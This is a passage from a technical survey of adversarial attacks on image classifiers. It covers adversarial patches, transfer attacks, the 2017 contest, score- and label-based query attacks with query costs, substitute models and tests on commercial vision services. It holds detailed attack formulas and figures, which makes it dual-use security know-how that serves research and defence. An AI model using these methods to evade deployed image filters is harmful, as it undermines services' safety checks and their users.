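A patch gives up on being inconspicuous. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced a small region of the picture completely and left everything else alone. They combined the universal perturbation's independence from any particular image with averaging over random transformations:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

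$A(p,x,l,t)$ is the picture made by applying a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or scaling, to patch $p$ and pasting the result onto image $x$ at location $l$. The average is over images, transformations and locations, so the finished patch should produce the target label $\hat y$ regardless of its location and surroundings.

In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch printed as a sticker and placed on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They think this works because each training picture has a single correct label, even if it shows several things, so a network learns to pick out whatever stands out most. The patch stands out more than any real object does. A picture of an actual toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, was far less effective.

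"Adversarial Patch" optimised a patch on five networks at once (Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19). To test the patch on an unseen network, it trained on four and attacked the fifth. It tested each patch size at random places on 400 random images. Reliably fooling an unseen network takes a much larger patch than an attacker would need to cause any wrong label on one known image, with the patch at one known location. The printed patch had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

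A patch can also be disguised as something harmless. Brown and colleagues constrained one to resemble a tie-dye peace sign, and it still kept much of its effect. In many services nobody looks at the uploads, and a person who did might mistake the patch for a sticker.

A patch can change pixel values within its region by as much as 255, which is outside the budgets used in most of this research. A defence that withstands every perturbation of 16/255 may therefore have no effect on a patch. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) made testing against patches easier by providing a ready-made set, computed with Brown and colleagues' ensemble method, that an operator can paste onto test images without running any optimisation.

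## Why do perturbations made on one model fool another?

A universal pattern computed only on VGG-16 changed more than half of the labels that GoogLeNet gave to ImageNet's validation images, even though the two networks have different layers and were trained separately. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) points out that the operator of a hosted classifier can keep the weights secret and limit the rate of queries. These usual precautions don't affect a transfer attack, which needs only a surrogate model trained on similar data.

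Nobody has fully explained why perturbations transfer between models. Researchers usually cite shared features, similar gradient directions, or flat regions of the loss, but the evidence for each is partial.

### Shared features, aligned gradients and flat regions

Networks trained on the same photographs may depend on the same parts of a picture. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) compares maps of the regions that contributed most to each label. The maps for Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152 were similar, while those for four defended models were different. Perturbations made on undefended networks also transfer poorly to defended ones, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the maps illustrate the similarity without measuring it, and two networks could depend on different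 properties of the same region, such as a dog's ear.

Similar architectures seem to share weaknesses, but some networks are probably also easier to fool, whatever the surrogate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a standard momentum attack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled three other convolutional networks on 37% to 58% of images. It fooled four vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them without relying mainly on convolutions, on only 14% to 28%. If architectural similarity fully explained this gap, a transformer surrogate should reverse it. Yet one attack computed on a transformer fooled the convolutional networks VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 on 80.3% and 76.1% of images, more often than it fooled any of the other three transformers.

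Attacks that disrupt features in the middle layers of the surrogate give mixed results too. On Inception-v3, the best of them in the benchmark (BFA) succeeded on 84.8% of images, but another (ILA) succeeded on 33.4%, less than the 37.4% of the plain momentum attack. For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that changing middle-layer features consistently works better than changing the final logits. An attack on the logits produced the chosen label on Inception-v3 for 19.4% of images, compared with 6.3% for one that fine-tuned middle-layer features and 46.9% for another that mixed in features from clean images.

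The argument from gradients is easiest to see with a linear score like the one used earlier, with 268,203 weights of equal size. Suppose the surrogate's weights and the attacked model's weights have the same sign at 51% of the values and opposite signs at the rest. The surrogate's perturbation then moves the attacked model's score by 2% of the maximum possible. A random pattern typically moves it by about 0.2%, so even this slight similarity makes the perturbation about ten times as effective as noise.

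The evidence that real networks behave like this is indirect. One attack in the benchmark, DRA, first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the way natural images of each class vary. This raised the success rate on Inception-v3 to 95.0% without changing Inception-v3. Networks trained on the same data should share directions that reflect that data, so we would expect this result if gradient alignment matters, but it doesn't directly measure the angle between two networks' gradients.

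The third idea concerns the shape of the loss around the finished image. If the attacked model's loss is a slightly shifted and distorted copy of the surrogate's, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the corresponding peak, whereas an image on a broad plateau will probably still have a high loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, define flatness in two ways. Let $L$ be the quantity that the attacker minimises (the usual loss with its sign reversed), and let $x'$ range over all images within a radius $\xi$ of the adversarial example $x$:

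$$\Psi_0(x)=\max_{x'}\big(L(x')-L(x)\big),\qquad \Psi_1(x)=\xi\,\max_{x'}\|\nabla L(x')\|_2$$

$\Psi_0$ is small when no nearby image is much worse for the attacker, and $\Psi_1$ is small when the loss changes slowly throughout the neighbourhood. With a very small radius, $\Psi_0$ is small almost anywhere, so a search that relies on it can settle in a poor spot. A search that relies on $\Psi_1$ can settle in a small flat area right beside a sharp change in the loss, which Zhang and colleagues call deceptive flatness. Their attack penalises a weighted sum of $\Psi_0$ and $\Psi_1$.

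Attacks that look for flat regions transfer well. In the benchmark, three of them (RAP, PGN and MEF) fooled Inception-v3 on 63.0%, 85.5% and 91.4% of images, compared with 37.4% for momentum alone. Flatness may not explain the whole gain, because some of these methods also combine gradients from many nearby images at every step, which takes more computation and may help independently of flatness. GNP, another attack that penalises steep gradients, reached only 45.8%.

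These explanations are compatible. Similar features would tend to produce similar gradients, and a flat region would make the remaining differences between two networks matter less.

### Overfitting the surrogate

An attacker who has the model's weights does far better with many small steps than with one large step, but one large step can work better against a model that wasn't used to compute the perturbation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, plain iteration fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6% of images but Inception-v3 on only 17.7%. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, fooled the surrogate on 49.2% and Inception-v3 on 32.8%.

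Kurakin and colleagues explain this by analogy with model training. A single step underfits the surrogate, while plain iteration overfits it. Iteration follows the gradient greedily at each step and can end at a local maximum that depends on details of the surrogate's weights, which other networks don't share. In the printed-photo experiment, the perturbations that were most effective digitally were similarly fragile.

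In 2016, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* had reported that one-step examples transfer better than iterative ones, and researchers came to see strength against the surrogate and transfer to other models as a trade-off. Momentum overturned this. The momentum attack keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

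The search starts with $g_0=0$ and the original image. The step size $\alpha$ is the budget divided by the number of steps, so with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, each step changes each pixel value by at most 1.6/255. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) stops an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The factor $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. At $\mu=0$ the method is plain iteration, and at $\mu=1$, the usual choice, every past gradient counts equally. Directions that persist across steps build up in the total and outweigh those that appear in only one gradient.

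The momentum attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of the benchmark's images and Inception-v3 on 37.4%, both higher than the single-step attack. The improvement on Inception-v3 was less than five percentage points, so momentum alone removed the trade-off but did not make transfer reliable.

Random resizing helps more. Before computing each gradient, the attacker resizes the current image at random and pads it to a fixed size. This resembles Expectation Over Transformation, except that the attacker doesn't expect the server to apply these changes. Resizing sends slightly different values through the surrogate's filters each time, so effects that depend on an exact pixel alignment tend to cancel out. Combining random resizing with momentum raised the success rate on Inception-v3 to 57.1%.

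More varied changes often help further, up to a point. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) used perturbations made on ResNet-50 to attack a transformer called ConViT. The attack succeeded 13.7% of the time with momentum alone, 41.3% with combinations of shifting, scaling, rotation and shearing, and 49.3% with full changes of perspective. Two kinds of free-form warping allow even more variety but reached only 37.5% and 23.0%. Liang and colleagues suspect that free warping disturbs the direction of the gradient. These results cover a single pair of networks.

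An attacker can also vary the surrogate itself by attacking several networks at once. The usual method averages their logits:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k f_k(x),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k=1$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the vector of logits from network $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. A quirk of one network now contributes only a fraction of the gradient, and an image that fools all the networks is more likely to fool another one. When Wang and colleagues added VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 to the ResNet-50 surrogate, the momentum attack's success rate against two transformers rose from 14.5% to 32.2% for ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% for Swin.

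### The 2017 contest

The NIPS 2017 contest tested these ideas on defences that the attackers hadn't seen. Contestants submitted programs, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences on secret images. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. An untargeted attack earned a point whenever a defence mislabelled an image. Each program had 500 seconds for a batch of 100 images, which ruled out the slowest searches.

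TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won both attack tracks with the momentum method. Its untargeted entry attacked eight networks together, seven of them from the Inception family, and scored 78.2%, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' one-step baseline. Using eight networks also contributed to this gap, so the gap overstates the effect of momentum alone.

Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile came a close second with 77.7% and also reported tests on networks the attack hadn't used. Huang's method took small gradient steps against up to seven networks at once, including Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, and applied small random changes of perspective before computing each gradient. It used another classifier's guess in place of the true label, which a real attacker might not have. Huang ran it on 18,000 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of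 16/255.

Inception-v4, which Huang had held out, mislabeled 91.69% of the perturbed images. Two held-out versions of Inception-v3, trained on adversarial examples from several networks, had error rates of 62.76% and 58.11%. The 91.69% error rate shows how vulnerable an ordinary network can be, but it doesn't measure transfer to an unrelated network, since the surrogates included two of the networks most closely related to Inception-v4. The surrogates also included two adversarially trained Inception networks, which probably made the perturbations more effective against the two Inception-v3 models.

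Average scores hid large differences between opponents. The best defence classified 95.3% of the adversarial images correctly overall, but only 11.8% of those from its most effective opponent. No defence classified more than 53.6% correctly against its most effective attack. TsAIL's winning entry fooled the most resistant defence on 13.6% of images, while Huang's fooled every defence on at least 34.1%. The worst case matters more to an operator than the average, because an attacker can choose the attack that works.

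### Breaking the contest's defences

Dong and colleagues tried to fool the defences that had resisted transfer. If defended models depend on different parts of the image, a perturbation fitted closely to an undefended surrogate will often alter parts that matter little to them. They therefore looked for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction give 225 copies, which would normally require 225 gradients per step.

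A shortcut reduces this to one. Moving a picture by a few pixels barely changes a convolutional network's output, so the gradient for a shifted picture is roughly the original gradient, shifted. Averaging all the shifted gradients is then the same as blurring one gradient with a small grid of weights $W$. With the fast gradient sign method, the attack becomes

$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W*\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

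where $*$ is convolution. Dong and colleagues used a 15×15 grid with the largest weights at the centre. They checked the assumption by shifting 1,000 images by up to ten pixels, and found that the loss of each of four networks varied smoothly. The resulting perturbations look smoother as well.

They tested the attack on eight defences at a budget of 16/255. Three were adversarially trained Inception networks, three were the contest's top-ranked defences, and two altered the image before classification. The table shows the average success rate over all eight. The four surrogates are Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-v2-152, all undefended.

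| Attack | Inception-v3 alone | Inception-v3 alone, smoothed | Four surrogates | Four surrogates, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 12% | 25% | 21% | 36% |
| Momentum | 14% | 30% | 46% | 73% |
| Random resizing | 20% | 41% | 62% | 82% |

Momentum barely improved on the one-step attack with a single surrogate, but with four it more than doubled the success rate, perhaps because no single network's quirks could then dominate the repeated steps. Smoothing helped in every comparison, and the full combination fooled the defences on 82% of images. One of those defences was the denoiser that had won the contest, built by a team that included Dong and two of his co-authors. The one-step attack from Inception-v3 had fooled it on 2.1% of images, and the full combination did so on 82.6%.

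Smoothing helps mainly against defended models. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it raised the success rate of the momentum attack on the undefended Inception-v3 only from 37.4% to 38.9%. The 82% figure was measured with the largest perturbation budget in common use, against defences from 2017 and 2018.

### From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3

Researchers have published many transfer attacks since the contest, often testing them under different conditions. Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred under the same conditions. For most untargeted attacks, they computed the perturbation on ResNet-50 in ten steps with a budget of 16/255, using the contest's 1,000 development images. The table shows a selection of the results, including those for ViT, a target less similar to ResNet-50.

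| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 99.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| One step | 49.2% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Momentum with random resizing | 98.7% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| PGN (seeks flat regions) | 98.7% | 85.5% | 50.1% |
| DeCoWA (limited elastic warping) | 92.6% | 94.2% | 59.8% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

Success on the surrogate barely predicts transfer. Plain iteration and OPS are nearly equal on the surrogate (first column) but 81 points apart on Inception-v3 (second column). DeCoWA did slightly better on Inception-v3 than on the surrogate.

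OPS puts more variation around a single surrogate than older methods do. Most attacks with transformed inputs use one family of changes, such as resizing. OPS treats each transformation followed by the surrogate as a slightly different model, so many transformations turn one network into a large collection of neighbouring models. It also adds random perturbations to the adversarial example, and searches for an image that works across both kinds of variation. In effect, it combines an ensemble with a search for flat regions, without a second trained network. Liang and colleagues note that it needs much more computation than methods with a single transformation, and that it still depends on a good choice of basic transformations. The extra computation matters little to someone preparing a few images.

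Wang and colleagues resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which is smaller than Inception-v3's normal input and probably makes the network less accurate even on clean images. This could inflate all the figures in the Inception-v3 column, but it can't explain a rise from 17.7% to 98.7%. OPS was less effective against most of the defences in the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones their inventors could have compared them with. One momentum variant, AI-FGTM, had a 33.0% success rate on Inception-v3, below that of the original momentum attack. Some published tests also don't round pixel values to whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPEG before measuring transfer.

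### Does disclosing a defence help an attacker?

The surrogates so far have mostly been undefended networks. Fenaux and colleagues also tested defended surrogates. They ran nine attacks on 181 models, divided between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs. On ImageNet, they attacked 68 undefended and 17 defended networks with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the average error rate over the nine attacks, using a surrogate of middling robustness to represent the defended surrogates.

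| ImageNet | Undefended model attacked | Defended model attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Undefended surrogate | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended surrogate | 32.4% | 32.6% |

Attacks worked better when the surrogate and the attacked model were both defended or both undefended. Against defended models, perturbations made on an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by fewer than two points, while those made on a defended surrogate raised it by about four. The strongest attacks followed this pattern, though some others did not. A test that uses only undefended surrogates can therefore make a defended model look safer than it is.

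So an operator who announces that a classifier has a defence tells attackers which kind of surrogate to use. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much this helps attackers, comparing an attacker's expected success in two games. In the first, the attacker and defender choose simultaneously, and the defender may choose at random between a defended and an undefended model. In the second, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice.

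The clearest example is VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also uses gradients from nearby images. Against a defended ImageNet model, it caused an error rate of 30.0% when the perturbations were made on an undefended surrogate and 36.4% when they were made on a defended one. If the defender keeps the choice of model secret and uses an undefended one about 22% of the time, the attacker can expect an error rate of 36.1%. If the defender openly uses a defended model, the attacker gets 36.4%, so disclosure raises the error rate by about a third of a percentage point. Across the nine attacks on ImageNet, disclosure raised it by between 0.02 and 0.64 points for six and made no difference for the other three.

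Fenaux and colleagues take this as a sign that transparency can conflict with security. In their model the conflict exists but is very small, because a sensible attacker would prepare for a defence anyway. Secrecy helps more against an attacker who guesses wrongly, by up to about six points in the VNI-FGSM example. Having a defence matters far more than keeping it secret, since the same attack, with its best surrogate, caused a 58.2% error rate on undefended models. Their result also covers only revealing that some defence exists. Publishing the exact method or the weights would help an attacker much more, and the game doesn't model that.

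### Smaller budgets and chosen labels

A white-box attacker needs far less than 16/255 to fool Inception-v3. A transfer attacker uses the rest of that budget to make up for an imperfect surrogate. In the linear example, suppose the two models' weights have the same sign at 60% of the values. The surrogate's perturbation then has a fifth of the effect of one made from the attacked model's own gradient, so the attacker needs five times the budget to produce the same shift.

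Measured transfer rates also tend to be lower at smaller budgets, though few of the measurements change only the budget. Huang found that success at 12/255 was similar to success at 16/255 and somewhat lower at smaller budgets. OPS fooled Inception-v3 on 98.7% of Wang and colleagues' images at 16/255. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests at 4/255, OPS with undefended surrogates raised the average error rate of undefended ImageNet models to 68.0%, from 24.2% before the attack. The two studies also used different surrogates, images and attacked models, so the entire drop can't be attributed to the budget. Even so, a transfer rate near 100% at 16/255 doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed with a change too small to see in a smooth part of an image, such as a clear sky.

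Making an unseen model produce a particular wrong label is even harder. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the region the model labels correctly, while a targeted attack has to move it into the region for one chosen label, and the borders between wrong labels may differ from network to network. The contest team FatFingers found that its targeted perturbations, each computed on a single network, lowered the accuracy of other networks but almost never produced the chosen label.

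The winning targeted attack in the contest scored 40.2%, about half the winning untargeted score, and every targeted entry failed completely against at least one defence. TsAIL had seen no targeted attacks transfer between models in its own experiments, so it aimed its entry at widely used public networks. Much of its score may therefore have come from defences built on those networks. Huang found that random changes to the image, which had helped the untargeted attack, sharply reduced the targeted attack's success, even on the surrogate models.

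Later methods have narrowed the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks on undefended models. Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of ten. OPS, which was nearly perfect when any error counted, produced the chosen label on Inception-v3 for 27.3% of images. L2T, which searches for a good combination of transformations at each step, reached 79.4% from the same ResNet-50 surrogate, but its success rate on an adversarially trained model was 0.2%.

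## What can an attacker achieve with only access to a hosted classifier?

A transfer attacker finishes the image before sending it to the hosted classifier. In a query attack, the attacker sends the classifier many variants of an image and uses each output to improve the next variant. This needs no surrogate model. The attacker also doesn't need to know how the server decodes and resizes uploads, because every output already reflects those steps. The drawback is the number of queries, which *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) puts at between a thousand and a million per image.

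What an attacker can achieve depends largely on what the service returns. Scores let the attacker tell whether a small change helped, even when the label stays the same. If the service returns only a label, most small changes have no visible effect.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can measure a gradient without computing it. The attack in *ZOO* (2017), short for zeroth order optimisation, moves one pixel value up and down by a small amount $h$ and compares the loss $f$:

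$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 at value $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Estimating the gradient for each value takes two queries, so the full gradient of a 299×299 RGB image would take 536,406 queries. An attacker with the model's weights can compute the same gradient in one backward pass.

The loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, with log-probabilities in place of logits. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus an amount that is the same for every label, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. A service that returns all 1,000 probabilities with enough decimal places therefore lets an attacker compute the same loss that the white-box attack optimises.

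*ZOO* saves queries by updating 128 values at a time, without first estimating the full gradient. It also searches for a 32×32 perturbation and enlarges it to cover the image, reducing the unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. In a test on 150 images that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, the attack caused a wrong label on 88.9%. Each attack used up to 192,000 single-value estimates, or 384,000 queries. The average L2 distortion was 1.20, about three times the 0.37 of the white-box attack.

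*ZOO* reports a targeted attack on Inception-v3 for only one image, a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. The attack first reached its target label, "grand piano", after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. In the successful image, "grand piano" ranked first with a probability of just over 0.6%, because every other label had less. A service that hides labels below some confidence threshold might have returned no label.

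Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed far fewer queries because they changed every value at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds random noise to the image and weights each noise pattern by the score it produces:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,F(x+\sigma\delta_i)$$

Here $F$ is the score of the target label, the $\delta_i$ are patterns of Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ sets their strength. The patterns come in pairs, $\delta$ and $-\delta$. If adding $\delta$ raises the score more than subtracting it does, the pair shifts the estimate in the direction of $\delta$. The attacker then takes a projected gradient step, using the estimate in place of the true gradient.

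Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per gradient estimate. These test only 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions, so a single estimate is almost entirely noise. The attack still works because the noise in successive estimates tends to cancel while the small correct part adds up. For the linear score used earlier, with $d$ weights of equal size, an attacker who adds up the estimates from $q$ queries and takes the sign of the sum can shift the score by about $\sqrt{q/(\pi d)}$ times the maximum possible shift, or 11.7% of it with 11,550 queries.

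At a budget of 12.75/255, a shift of 11.7% matches what a white-box attacker would get from a budget of about 1.5/255. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed almost exactly that budget, on average, to give an image a random label on Inception-v3. The 11,550 queries are the median that Ilyas and colleagues measured for random labels at 12.75/255, with a success rate of 99.2% on 1,000 images. The close agreement is partly luck, since Inception-v3 isn't linear and the real attack doesn't simply add up its estimates. But the formula does suggest that halving the budget, which makes the perturbation less visible, should take about four times as many queries.

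These laboratory tests leave out the rounding that a hosted service imposes. The noise in the NES experiments had a standard deviation of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness step. If a picture starts with whole-number brightness values, saving the noisy copy as an 8-bit file would erase the noise from about 95% of those values. *ZOO*'s changes of 0.0001 would disappear. The query counts for gradient estimation may therefore not apply to a service that accepts only image files.

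### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without gradients altogether. Their attack makes a random change, keeps it if the loss falls and discards it otherwise. The loss is the true label's lead over its closest competitor:

$$L=f_y(x')-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x')$$

where $f_k$ is the score for label $k$. Once $L$ is negative, the classifier has the label wrong.

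The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe up or down by the full budget. Each later round picks a square at a random position and shifts each colour channel inside it up or down by the full budget. On a 299×299 image, the squares shrink from about 67 pixels wide at first to about 4 pixels near the end of a 10,000-query run.

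Squares suit convolutional networks because their filters look at small square patches. For a given number of changed pixels, a solid square completely fills more filter positions than any other shape, so it can disturb the first layer's output the most. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50. The attack needed 73 queries on average when it changed squares, with one direction per colour channel, and 401 when each round changed the same number of scattered pixels in independent directions. They also proved that a similar search settles at a point where the gradient is close to zero, though the proof assumes a smooth loss and ignores the budget.

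On Inception-v3, with a perturbation budget of 12.75/255, the attack caused a wrong label on 99.7% of the images that the network had classified correctly. The median was 24 queries, but a minority of images needed far more, which raised the average to 197. Five other score-based attacks averaged between 424 and 957 queries on the same network at the same budget. Rounding should matter little, since every change uses the whole budget.

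With the smaller budget of 4/255, where the changes are hard to see, the success rate was 94.6% and the median number of queries was 391. Under the linear argument, the number of queries should rise about tenfold. The median rose 16-fold and the average fivefold.

For a targeted attack, the lead over the closest competing label was a poor objective. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the closest competitor keeps changing, so successive changes to the image undo each other. They used the cross-entropy for the target label instead, and made the classifier assign a randomly chosen label to each of 1,000 images with a median of 2,859 queries, about a quarter of the NES figure for the same network and budget.

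The attack works less well under an L2 limit. With a limit of 5, it failed on 7.1% of images when any wrong label counted and on 33.5% when the label was fixed in advance. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents an even simpler attack, SimBA, which fits in fewer than 20 lines of code. SimBA picks a direction at random from a fixed set and adds it to the image or subtracts it. The directions are all at right angles to one another, so a later step can't correct an earlier one, and progress stops when the budget runs out.

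In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests under the same L2 limit, SimBA failed to cause any wrong label on 35.5% of Inception-v3 images. SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but these averages count only successful attacks. On the images where these two attacks and a third all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352. Published query counts are therefore hard to compare without the failure rates.

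### When the service returns less

If the service returns only the top label and its score, an attacker who starts from a photograph of skiers and wants the label "dog" gets no score for "dog". Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture of a dog. Their attack changes that picture in small steps towards the photograph of the skiers while keeping "dog" as the top label. Between steps, it uses NES to raise the score for "dog". On Inception-v3, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

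If the service returns only a label, the same attack needs a replacement for the score. Ilyas and colleagues sent 50 noisy copies of each image and counted how many kept the target label. An image deep inside the region for "dog" keeps its label under noise more often than one near the edge, so the count behaves like a score. But each count takes 50 queries, so the median number of queries rose about 54-fold, to 2.7 million. The attack succeeded on 90% of the 100 images tested.

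Other attacks move along the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. As Li and colleagues describe it, the Boundary Attack starts from an image with the label the attacker wants, then repeatedly moves it closer to the original, accepting only moves that keep the label. Its successor, HopSkipJump, needs fewer queries. It first runs a binary search along the line between the current image and the original. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. Close to the boundary, a tiny change can flip the label, so HopSkipJump uses labels there to estimate which way the boundary faces. It then moves the image accordingly and searches again.

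With few queries, these methods still do much worse than the best score-based attack. *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) allowed each attack 2,500 queries per image against an undefended ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 76.5%. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, random squares reduced accuracy to 5.2%, while HopSkipJump reduced it only to 66.0%. The Boundary Attack, under an L2 limit of 5, reduced it to 64.9%. NES also had the scores but reduced accuracy only to 61.2%, so scores help this much only if the attack uses them efficiently.

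The table gives results on Inception-v3. A budget of 12.75/255 equals the 0.05 that most of this literature uses. The *ZOO* attack had no fixed budget.

| Attack | Service returns | Goal | Budget | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZOO* | all scores | any wrong label | average L2 of 1.20 | 88.9% | not stated (at most 384,000) |
| SimBA | all scores | any wrong label | L2 of 5 | 64.5% | 564 |
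| Square | all scores | any wrong label | L2 of 5 | 92.9% | 385 |
| Square | all scores | any wrong label | 12.75/255 | 99.7% | 24 |
| Square | all scores | any wrong label | 4/255 | 94.6% | 391 |
| Square | all scores | chosen label | 12.75/255 | 100% | 2,859 |
| NES | all scores | chosen label | 12.75/255 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| NES, from a target image | top label and its score | chosen label | 12.75/255 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
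| NES, with noisy copies | top label only | chosen label | 12.75/255 | 90% | 2.7 million |

### What the queries cost

Ilyas and colleagues quote a price from 2018. Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median NES attack with full scores would cost

$$(11{,}550-2{,}500)\times\frac{\$2.40}{1{,}000}=\$21.72$$

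The same calculation gives $113 if the attacker sees only the top label and its score, and $6,474 if the attacker sees only the label. The free allowance would cover the typical untargeted Square attack many times over. These figures combine query counts from attacks on Inception-v3 with the price of a Clarifai model that detects unsafe images. Attacking the Clarifai model might take more or fewer queries.

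Queries also take time. At ten queries a second, the 11,550 queries for a targeted attack with scores take about 19 minutes, and the 2.7 million without scores take about three days. Hiding the scores therefore means a targeted attack by this method needs over 200 times as many queries, but the attack is still possible, and a better label-only attack would narrow the gap.

### Substitute models trained on the answers

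An attacker can also use the queries to label training data, an approach Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016. The attacker generates a set of images, has the service label them, and trains a substitute model on the results. The attacker then carries out an ordinary transfer attack, using a surrogate trained to imitate this particular classifier. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can perturb any number of further images without contacting the service again.

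The substitute approach works best on small problems. *ZOO* compares it with its own attack, which queries the classifier directly, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Perturbations made on the substitute with the fast gradient sign method caused a wrong label on 40.6% of the digits and 76.1% of the photographs. When the attacker wanted a chosen label, the substitute's best success rates with any method were 26.7% and 11.5%. *ZOO*'s attack succeeded at least 96.8% of the time on every task.

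The substitute had two advantages in this comparison. It had the same architecture as the attacked model, which a real attacker might not know, and the fast gradient sign method could change each pixel value by up to 102 out of 255, enough to make a photograph look badly damaged. Its disadvantage was that the researchers started its training from only 150 images. They didn't try the approach on Inception-v3, because a substitute of comparable size would need a huge number of labelled queries.

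If a service uses ordinary ImageNet categories, an attacker has little reason to train a substitute model, since public networks already serve that purpose. Training one makes more sense when the service uses a private list of labels. An attacker can also combine a substitute with queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention earlier work that uses a substitute's gradients to narrow down which directions the queries should test. This saves queries, but the attacker has to train the substitute first.

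### Tests on commercial services

In work from 2016 and 2017, Papernot and colleagues attacked the commercial platforms MetaMind, Amazon Web Services and the Google Cloud Prediction API. Ilyas and colleagues report that the attacks used substitute models and got past several defences. But customers of the Google service trained classifiers on their own data, and the researchers had trained theirs on small datasets such as handwritten digits. Their attack on it was untargeted. These results show that the method works through a remote interface, but they provide little evidence about a large photograph classifier that the company has trained itself.

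Yanpei Liu and colleagues attacked such a classifier, Clarifai's, in a 2017 paper. They computed perturbations on several ImageNet networks together and sent no queries to refine them. Ilyas and colleagues report that only 18% of the targeted images produced the intended result. Later work sometimes overstates the danger. *PuriDefense* cites the 2017 paper for the claim that attacks with a limited number of queries achieve high success rates on Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision, although the Clarifai attack wasn't a query attack.

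Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision. The service chose from thousands of labels, and Google had never published the full list. It returned a varying number of labels, with confidence scores that didn't behave like probabilities. The researchers started from a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looks like a group of skiers. The service labelled it "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%. It also returned "snow" at 84%, along with "arctic" and "winter", so it still recognised much of the scene.

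*Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) dates this test to December 2017 and estimates that it took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries. The evidence is a single image with a perturbation budget of 25.5/255, twice what the same researchers used on Inception-v3 and well above the largest budget in the 2017 contest. In 2019, Guo, Gardner and colleagues tested SimBA on Google Cloud Vision with 50 random images, and the attack succeeded on about 70% of them within 5,000 queries.

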